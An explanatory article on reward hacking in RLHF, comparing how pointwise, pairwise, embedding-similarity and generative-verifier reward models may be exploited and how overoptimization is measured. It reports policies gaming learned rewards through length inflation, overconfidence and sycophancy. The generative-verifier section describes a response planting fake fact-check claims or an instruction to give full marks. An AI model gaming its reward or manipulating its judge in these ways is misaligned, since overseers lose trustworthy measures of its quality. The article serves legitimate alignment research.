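# Does the Architecture of a Reward Model Change How Easily a Policy Can Exploit It?

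## How a policy comes to exploit a reward model

A reward model is a program that reads a language model's response to a prompt and returns a number. During training, an optimizer uses these numbers to adjust the language model, making responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind this method, the language model being trained is called the policy. The reward stands in for something harder to measure, such as how helpful or truthful a response is, and a policy can raise its reward without improving on those qualities. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation. Reward models differ in whether they read one response or compare two, and in whether they return only a number or write a verdict in words. These design choices may affect how soon exploitation begins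 and how much harm it does, which matters to anyone choosing a reward model.

### Why developers learn a reward instead of writing one

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output. It can run code against its tests, or compare the last line of a calculation with the known answer, and give a reward of 1 or 0. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that such checkers need problems with an accessible correct answer. A request to explain a diagnosis gently or to tighten a cover letter has none. Even where a checker exists, it covers only a narrow part of quality. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists helpfulness, safety, tone and style among the things checkers leave out. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe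 how a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

People can say which of two cover letters they prefer even if they can't write a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from such choices.

### Once round the training loop

The loop starts with a language model that already follows instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another language model marks the better one. A large collection of these marked pairs is the preference data.

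Next comes the reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes the usual build: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final hidden state (the internal vector at the end of the text) into one number. To fit that number to the preference data, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

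P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses to the same prompt have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the choices in the data as closely as possible. Adding ten to every score would change none of the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

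Then the reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the optimizer changes the policy's weights a little, and the updated policy responds to the next batch. This repeats for thousands of batches, and the reward model usually stays fixed throughout.

The optimizer must decide which responses to reinforce, and a popular rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

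A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. An error that raises every score in the group by the same amount cancels out, so only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt can affect what the policy learns.

Most RLHF runs also keep the policy near its starting point with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages their log probability under the policy minus their log probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would almost never write. Lambert calls this penalty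 the most popular form of restraint as of 2026, but reports that it is turned off in many runs with checkable rewards.

A reward model can also improve responses without further training. In best-of-n, the starting model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is an easy way to study exploitation, because a larger n means harder optimization. Many papers state the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model as log(n) − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this is only an upper bound, so a plot that uses the formula may overstate how far best-of-n is from the starting model.

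### How rare errors become common

The reward can be treated as true quality plus an error. Before training the policy, developers check the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which averages over the errors in those pairs. Optimization instead selects for high reward, which a response can receive because it is good or because the model overrates it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* expresses the problem in statistical terms, as the loss of true quality at the responses that optimization selects.

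An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a quirk that earns three undeserved points, and all other responses score alike. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain the quirk, so it barely affects held-out accuracy. Best-of-n returns a quirky response about 10% of the time with n = 100 and about 63% of the time with n = 1,000. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, Lambert derives an exact formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Under this formula, the quirk's share of responses rises from 0.1% to 29% at β = 0.5 and to 64% at β = 0.4.

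That calculation keeps the reward model's errors fixed while the policy shifts towards them. In real training the errors also tend to get worse, because the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the preference data, and training has not corrected the reward model's scores on such text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes hacking as worsening as the policy drifts in this way.

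*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the selection. It examined models that answer questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning, and used a separate oracle to judge whether high-reward responses were hacks. In a range of settings, hacks were more common among responses whose reward had risen than among responses in general. The results depended heavily on how much the reward took into account. On questions about charts, a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

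Length bias is the standard example of an error in a learned reward. People often prefer the fuller of two answers, so a reward model can learn to give a small bonus for length itself. The table applies a hypothetical bonus of 0.1 points per extra hundred words to a GRPO group of four responses, first when all four are equally good and then when C is truly better by two points.

| Response | Words | Score, all equally good | Advantage | Score, C truly better | Advantage |
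|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | −1.34 | 2.0 | −0.72 |
| B | 200 | 2.1 | −0.45 | 2.1 | −0.61 |
| C | 300 | 2.2 | +0.45 | 4.2 | +1.72 |
| D | 400 | 2.3 | +1.34 | 2.3 | −0.39 |

When C stands out, the optimizer mostly reinforces C, and length hardly matters. When the responses are equally good, only length separates their scores, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns the length bonus into a full-sized training signal. In that case, a bonus a tenth as large would give exactly the same advantages. One variant of GRPO drops the division, which would keep the advantages in the equal group between −0.15 and +0.15. Lambert notes that this variant also learns less from hard problems on which only one or two attempts succeed.

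In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found on three datasets that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model that scores one response at a time. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger policy's average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word pieces) while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The smaller policy also gained on that benchmark, but on a second one, AlpacaEval, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. Because the same training run can raise the score on one benchmark and lower it on another, a single evaluator gives only weak evidence about whether a policy has exploited its reward model.

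Length has received so much attention partly because it is easy to count. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model came to overrate apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, made it extremely flattering toward users. Lambert treats this as the same kind of failure, which preference data can contribute to when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive.

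### What counts as exploitation

A policy exploits a reward model when it raises its measured reward in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the reward was meant to measure. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An exploiting policy may earn high reward even on prompts it has never seen, because it has learned the wrong task. Some definitions are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward ends up lower than that of the policy it started from. The smaller Qwen3 policy meets this definition, if one trusts AlpacaEval, and the larger one does not, although its responses doubled in length. The broader definition is more useful for comparing designs because it also covers policies that gain measured reward without improving, before their true reward falls below where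 it started.

No design can rule out exploitation. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all policies that choose at random among actions, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. The result has limited reach in practice, since a real training run visits only a few of those policies, and useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies. Still, it makes it more reasonable to ask how much exploitation a design allows than whether it allows any. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They found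 that optimizing too far against an imperfect copy lowers the gold score, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### Three places where architecture could matter

A reward model's design could change which errors it makes. A model that is given a correct answer alongside the response is less likely to overrate a confident falsehood than one that must judge from the text alone. But reducing one type of error may not reduce exploitation overall. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Responses got shorter, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The penalty had shifted the policy from exploiting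 one error to exploiting another. An architecture that corrects a known bias could do the same, so its effect on exploitation is uncertain until someone checks what the policy does instead.

Design could also alter how easily the policy finds an error. In this type of reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from responses it writes, so an error that gives a huge score to a bizarre string of symbols does no harm if the policy never produces that string. An error related to length is easier to find, because any two responses are likely to differ in length, and every group of responses therefore gives some indication of whether longer or shorter ones score higher. A finely graded score gives such indications for small changes, whereas a pass/fail verdict gives none until a response crosses the threshold. Lambert makes the related point that a strong optimizer is more likely to exploit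 a reward with a smooth surface.

The architecture could also change how strongly the training signal pushes the policy towards an error once the policy has found it. The table above shows one error with two very different pushes. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes, measured reward and true quality both rise slowly. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. A reward model that gives a weak signal can also look safer than it is, because after a fixed number of steps the policy will have learned little and so exploited little.

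The question is whether changing only the form of the reward model makes true quality rise for longer before it diverges from measured reward, and fall less afterwards. The starting policy, prompts, preference data and optimizer stay the same, and every reward model is built from the same underlying language model.

"Form" has to include both the network and the step that turns its output into a reward, because changing that step alone can change the outcome. Li and colleagues kept the Skywork model and multiplied its reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group. The larger Qwen3 policy then scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, slightly higher than in the ordinary run, and its responses were about half as long, at 1,178 tokens.

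Converting reward scores to a different scale can reverse what the policy learns, even if the ranking stays the same. For example, if four responses score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the third has an advantage of −0.52 under GRPO, and the optimizer makes it less likely. If each score is replaced with a win-rate reward, the share of the other responses that it beats, the third response beats two of three. Its advantage becomes +0.45, and the optimizer makes it more likely. A model that compares two responses needs a conversion of this type before it can reward a single response, while a model that scores one response does not. An experiment that swaps one model for the other therefore usually changes both the network and the conversion, and attributing the result to either requires a further run that changes only one of them.

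## Four kinds of reward model and how each computes a reward

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the policy writes two responses. Response A correctly explains that cold speeds up the recrystallization of starch, which makes the crumb firm. Response B confidently says that the dry air of the fridge draws water out of the loaf, which is plausible but wrong, since bread goes stale in a sealed bag too. The four common kinds of reward model compute a reward for these responses in different ways. The examples below use invented scores to illustrate the real calculations.

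### Pointwise models

The input is the prompt followed by one response. The small layer that turns the final hidden state into a score is a linear head, which takes the place of the layer that would otherwise compute probabilities for the next token. It has one learned weight for each of the several thousand numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, the only position in a left-to-right model that can draw on the whole response. Suppose the head gives A a reward of 1.3 and B a reward of 0.8. The Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer A is then σ(1.3 − 0.8) = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

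Training on the preference data minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.47. The gradient step raises A's score and lowers B's, and the gradient on each score has magnitude 0.38, which is one minus the predicted probability of that choice. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 0.97 and the gradient has magnitude 0.62 in the opposite direction. Once the chosen response leads by three points, the magnitude falls to 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong or barely right. The loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Lambert notes that the Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score gap to account for this, and that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it no longer helped much.

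The two responses are compared only in the training loss. When the model scores B, its input includes neither A nor a reference answer, so any information about stale bread needed to judge B must already be in its weights. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing text with any feature that training has linked to high scores. If a more confident tone adds 0.6 points, a more confident B scores 1.4 and overtakes A at 1.3. B gains those 0.6 points regardless of what the other responses contain. The head also sets no upper limit on the score. An implicit reward model has the same weaknesses, although it has no head and computes its score from the probabilities that two language models assign to the response.

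### Pairwise cross-encoders

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argue in *LLM-Blender* that scoring responses one at a time can miss small differences between good ones. Their model, PairRanker, joins the prompt and both responses into one sequence, with a special marker before each part. Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, can then relate "starch" in A to "water" in B. A small network takes the vectors at the markers for the prompt and A and outputs a score for A. It does the same for B, and the difference between the scores is the model's confidence that A is better.

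Other designs get a probability directly. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, ask a language model whether one response is better than the other and use the probability that it answers "yes". *GRAM* (2025) similarly uses the probability of a label token for the preferred response.

The order of the responses can change the result. The model encodes each token's position, and in a left-to-right model the second response's tokens can draw on the first response, but not the reverse. Suppose the model prefers A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. In both orders it favors whichever response comes first. Xu and colleagues average the two probabilities, which here gives

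½ (0.70 + 0.40) = 0.55

This average guarantees that two identical responses get exactly 0.5. It also shows only a weak preference for A, 5 percentage points above an even chance, while swapping the order moves the probability by 30 points. A common alternative is to record a tie whenever the two orders disagree, which would discard A's lead.

Position effects in real models can be larger than this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a judge that compares two responses, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6 with them in the other. Averaging over both orders removes the bias from such a model's output, but much of the remainder may be noise, so it is better to reduce the bias during training. Xu and colleagues include both orders of every pair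 in the same batch and add a small penalty on the squared difference between the two probabilities. For A and B, the penalty would be 0.09 before weighting.

A pairwise model can only reward a response by comparing it with another. Xu and colleagues use a known good answer, so the reward is the probability that the response beats it. *GRAM* also compares each response with a reference response. PairRanker can instead compare every response with every other, in both orders, which takes 56 runs of the model for a group of eight. A quicker method keeps the winner of each comparison and needs only seven comparisons, but it is designed to find the best response rather than to score all eight.

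Including the competing response in the input helps if it exposes an error, but it also gives a policy a way to exploit the model that a pointwise model does not have. For example, B could add that "a common myth blames the starch", which might make A look mistaken when the model processes them together. Averaging over both orders does not prevent this.

The reward can also depend on which other response it is compared with. Pointwise scores always put responses in a consistent order, but pairwise verdicts may not: A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025, *TrustJudge*) tested small sets of responses with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and found contradictions in 15.2% of them. Most involved ties, for example when A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C. If a policy's responses are always compared with the same one, the policy could learn to beat that response without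 improving in general.

Xu and colleagues argue that a probability is a safer reward than an unbounded score because it levels off. Raising the score gap by one point adds 23 percentage points to the probability when the two responses have equal scores, but only 3 when the first already leads by three points, so the policy gains little from raising the score of a response that is well ahead. The levelling off comes from converting the score gap into a probability rather than from reading two responses together, and their own pointwise formula, σ(r_response − r_opponent), has it too. GRPO may remove this protection, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies the small differences left near a probability of 1.

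### Embedding-similarity rewards

An encoder turns a text into an embedding, a single vector meant to represent its content. For this kind of reward, the encoder processes the response and a reference answer separately. The reward is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses three. The reference answer's embedding is (2, 1, 2), A's is (2, 2, 1) and B's is (2, −1, 2). Each vector has length 3, so A's reward is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89 and B's is (4 − 1 + 4)/9 = 0.78.

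B scores fairly high for a wrong answer. This can easily happen in practice because B is about the same subject as the reference and uses many of the same words. The two texts are compared only after each has been encoded as a vector, so no step compares "starch" with "water". If the encoder has blurred that difference, the cosine can't recover it. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism: older automatic metrics, including ones based on language models, depend heavily on high-quality references, and changes in meaning easily throw them off.

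Like a pointwise model, this model takes the dot product of a vector computed from the response and a second vector. In a pointwise model the second vector is w, which is the same for every prompt. Here it comes from the reference, so it changes with the prompt, and a stylistic habit raises the reward only to the extent that the references share it. The policy doesn't have the reference, but over many prompts it could learn what references tend to look like and fill its responses with likely topic words in the usual style.

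The reward also depends on what the response is compared with. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier ranking method, SimCLS, that scores each candidate by its cosine similarity to the prompt. Used as a training reward, this score could encourage the policy to repeat the prompt. Preference embeddings, despite the similar name, use a learned comparison between vectors instead of measuring closeness.

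### Generative verifiers

A generative verifier keeps the language model's output layer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" placed after a problem and a proposed solution. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token, say 0.80 for A and 0.72 for B.

A model that answers "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first is almost a pointwise model. Its output layer computes each token's raw score as the dot product of that token's weight vector w and the final hidden state h. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the probability of "Yes" is σ((w_yes − w_no) · h), which is a linear head followed by a sigmoid. The main difference is that these weights start out already trained to predict the words "Yes" and "No", while a new head is trained from scratch.

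Reasoning changes the computation much more. The verifier first writes a rationale, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on both the rationale and the response. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a solution to a school math problem about streaming subscriptions was wrong because it overlooked the word "each" in the prices. A verifier with a numerical output gave the solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier recalculated the price, found the mistake and gave it 0.0015. They chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often reasoning catches such mistakes.

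Different rationales can produce different rewards for the same response. Suppose three rationales about B end with "Yes" probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, with the first so high because that rationale missed the error. The average is 0.35, but a training run that samples only one rationale could give B a reward of 0.90. Zhang and colleagues average over 32 rationales by default, so each reward takes a lot of computation.

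For open-ended requests, a generative verifier, or judge, often writes a score instead. Suppose it gives these probabilities to scores on a ten-point scale:

| Response | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 70% | 25% | 7 | 7.2 |
| B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 7 | 6.9 |

The expected score is the sum of each score times its probability, so for A it is 6 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.70 + 8 × 0.25 = 7.2. If the judge writes the most likely score, A and B tie and the information in the other columns is lost.

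*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares using a judge's most likely score with using its expected score. On the benchmark RewardBench, with a nine-point scale and no reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the expected score was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a 99-point scale instead reduced ties to 24% for Llama but increased them to 20% for GPT-4o.

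When judges reasoned before scoring, their score distributions were narrower. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the expected score then recovers less information, because most of the uncertainty lies in which rationale the judge happens to write. In 30 of the 40 comparisons that used expected scores, judges were more accurate without reasoning. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because they trained their verifiers to reason about solutions, while these judges were general-purpose or previously trained.

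Under GRPO, if a group contains only responses A and B, any gap between their rewards produces advantages of +1 and −1. The optimizer would therefore treat 1.3 against 0.8, 0.89 against 0.78 and 7.2 against 6.9 the same way. If both responses score 7, the policy gets no learning signal from them. The size of the gaps matters only when a group has three or more responses.

A generative verifier can use whatever the developer puts in its prompt, such as one or more responses, grading criteria, or a reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), for example, supplies a reference answer and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward. If the prompt includes the starch explanation, the verifier should be much less likely to accept B.

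The policy's text goes into the same prompt, which gives the policy its main new way to exploit the judge. B could include a claim that its author has checked the facts, a flattering evaluation for the judge to copy, or an instruction to give full marks. The judge's reasoning may expose such a trick, but the policy could also learn to write responses that lead that reasoning to the wrong conclusion.

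### The names combine separate choices

Papers classify reward models differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) uses a single list of types, in which models that take a pair of responses are a branch of those that output numbers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) uses a grid. One axis is the output, which can be a number, a written critique with a number, or a critique from which a program extracts the score. The other is whether the model scores responses individually or picks the best. A grid is more useful for comparing architectures because it shows which pairs of models differ in only one respect.

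This classification still leaves out some choices, such as whether a model learns from pairs of responses. Two recent judges, Hu and colleagues' CE-RM and the model that Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *IRPM*, learn from pairs but score one response at a time. Each writes out its reasoning before writing a score.

| Model | Responses in the input | Source of the reward | Reasoning first | Reference answer | Training labels |
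|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pointwise model | One | Linear head | No | No | Preferred response in each pair |
| PairRanker | Two | Difference between two scores | No | No | Which response is closer to a reference |
| Xu and colleagues' model | Two | Probability of "yes" | No | Yes, as the opponent | Preferred response in each pair |
| Zhang and colleagues' reasoning verifier | One | Average probability of "Yes" | Yes | Only when preparing training data | Correct or incorrect |
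| IRPM and CE-RM | One | Written score | Yes | No | Preferred response in each pair |

Some models don't fit a single label. CLoud, which Liu and colleagues' survey describes as a hybrid, writes a critique and then gets its score from a separate numerical head. The model in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) takes two responses but can score a single response if the second slot is empty. Liu, Wang and colleagues call their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, pointwise because it gives each response its own score, but it can read several responses at once, so one response's score may depend on the others.

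IRPM uses pairs of responses to train a judge that scores one response at a time. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques and scores for the chosen response and four for the rejected one, seeing only one response at a time. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6, and the rejected response gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The judge earns +1 for each chosen-response score above the rejected group's mean of 6 and −1 otherwise, so the first three earn +1 and the last earns −1. For the rejected response, scores below the chosen group's mean of 7 earn +1. GRPO then reinforces the critiques and scores that earned higher rewards within each group. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge in proportion to its Bradley–Terry preference for the chosen response, but the judge kept spreading its scores further apart until training collapsed.

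They also compared three reward models using the same data and the same underlying model, Qwen3-32B. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 71.6% for a standard pointwise model, 77.1% for IRPM and 77.7% for a judge that read both responses. Reading two responses instead of one therefore made little difference on average, though the pairwise judge was 4.7 points better on one benchmark and 3.5 points worse on the other. The larger gap between the standard model and IRPM reflects the combined effect of written output, reasoning and a different training method. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the critique lowered IRPM's average from 74.0% to 71.6%, so reasoning probably explains part of the gap. These results measure accuracy on fixed pairs, not how easily a policy trained to maximize the judges' rewards could exploit them.

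IRPM still produces ties, which occurred on 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. For a group of eight responses, IRPM needs eight evaluations, while the pairwise judge RRM needed 32 comparisons in Song and colleagues' setup.

CE-RM is a judge that first writes grading criteria from the prompt alone, then evaluates each response against them and gives a score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Hu and colleagues found that finer steps, such as 0.1, often produced scores with little basis in the evaluation. In a preliminary test without any training, they had the model Qwen3-Max use the same criteria for all responses to a prompt. Compared with writing new criteria after reading each response, this raised accuracy from 90.3% to 90.6% on a benchmark with two responses per prompt and from 81.5% to 83.0% on one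 with six.

Writing the criteria first also prevents one possible form of exploitation. If the judge writes them after reading B, B's emphasis on moisture could lead the judge to make "explains moisture loss" a criterion. In CE-RM, the response can't affect the criteria, but it could still affect the evaluation, and the judge may also adjust the score for qualities that the criteria don't cover.

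Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B against CE-RM and against a similar judge that wrote its criteria after reading each response. With groups of eight, the policy trained against CE-RM scored 77.6 on Arena-Hard and the policy trained against the other judge scored 72.1, up from 66.5 before training. The two judges had similar training data and training budgets, so the difference probably comes from the criteria. The reason CE-RM's criteria helped is less clear. The policy trained against the other judge may have learned to influence that judge's criteria, or its reward may just have been noisier.

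## Measuring how quickly a policy exploits a reward model

To tell whether a policy is still improving or has already passed its best, researchers must measure its true quality repeatedly during training. A single benchmark score per policy, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison of two judges, can't show this. Repeated human judgments are too expensive, so most experiments use a stronger model, called the gold judge, instead.

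### The original gold-judge experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set out the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The small model supplied the reward, while the gold judge scored the responses without affecting the optimization. The main runs had no KL penalty to discourage the policy from drifting away from its starting point.

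Gold reward rose and then fell, although the small model's score kept climbing. With larger reward models, gold reward peaked higher and later. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped considerably, while making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the optimization than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

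The experiment used GPT-3-generation models, and all of its reward models were pointwise, so the results don't compare architectures. Its method for summarizing a whole training run in two numbers is still useful.

### The fitted curves

Let d = √KL, with KL measured from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

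Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how much true quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and β describes how fast that gain shrinks with distance. The authors chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their best-of-n curves may place the peak at too large a distance, because the usual KL formula can overstate the distance. Beirami and colleagues propose a more accurate estimate.

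The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0

log d* = α/β − 1

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* into the curve gives a peak gold reward of βd*. The table compares two hypothetical reward models that both have α = 1.

| KL | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 1.12 |
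| 55 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| 148 | 0.00 | −3.05 |

Raising β by 25% moves the peak from a KL of about 20 to about 7.4, a drop of 63%, and lowers the peak gold reward by 24%. On the best-of-n curve, which peaks at d = α/(2β), the same change would reduce the peak's KL by only 36%. So in reinforcement learning, a modest difference in β between two architectures could greatly change when over-optimization begins.

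That sensitivity also makes the peak hard to locate, because a small error in estimating β produces a large error in the predicted peak. The curve is also nearly flat around the peak. With β = 0.4, stopping at a KL of 7.4 instead of 20 lowers gold reward by only 0.16 from its maximum of 1.79. Comparing gold reward at several fixed distances is therefore more reliable than comparing the locations of the peaks. The run has to go far enough to show a difference, since the two models in the table have the same gold reward at a KL of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

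The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The curves are reasonable summaries of a run, but I would not trust them far beyond the measured range.

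### How much optimization the data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K, they prove that

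gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K exceeds the second limit, further optimization can't raise the bound, but it can still exploit errors. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that limit from 7.1 to 13.3. Five hundred times as much data therefore supports not quite twice the KL divergence, and the largest possible gain rises by 37%.

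They tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and pointwise models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the results at that size don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. With the larger models, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels had no added noise.

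Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They either picked the best of up to 8,192 responses from the starting model or reweighted those responses to imitate reinforcement learning. Neither method can produce the unfamiliar text that a policy may learn to write over thousands of updates. The researchers also enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, so the larger datasets were more varied too.

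The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so no architecture can exceed it in this idealized setting. But the proof assumes that the quality of one response carries no information about the quality of another. Real reward models generalize between responses, and an architecture that generalizes better could learn more from the same comparisons. The result is still a reason to report peak KL together with dataset size, because the same architecture should peak at a different KL with more data.

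### Measuring exploitation without a peak

Some runs never reach a peak. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, handle this with what they call a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in measured reward)

The index is the share of the gain in measured reward that is not matched by a gain in gold reward. Both rewards are put on a common scale using the spread of scores on responses from the starting policies. If measured reward rises by 2 standard deviations and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means gold reward has fallen. With best-of-64, the average index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

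Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs ended with indices between 0.41 and 0.66, yet gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger decline. In the earlier PPO experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training sooner. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is robust, unless the policy moved far enough to test it.

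The index needs to appear beside the gold gain, because a reward model with a weak training signal could look robust on the index alone. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends using the degree of over-optimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of the two rewards instead of their means. It points out that comparing means misses disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which have more influence on training.

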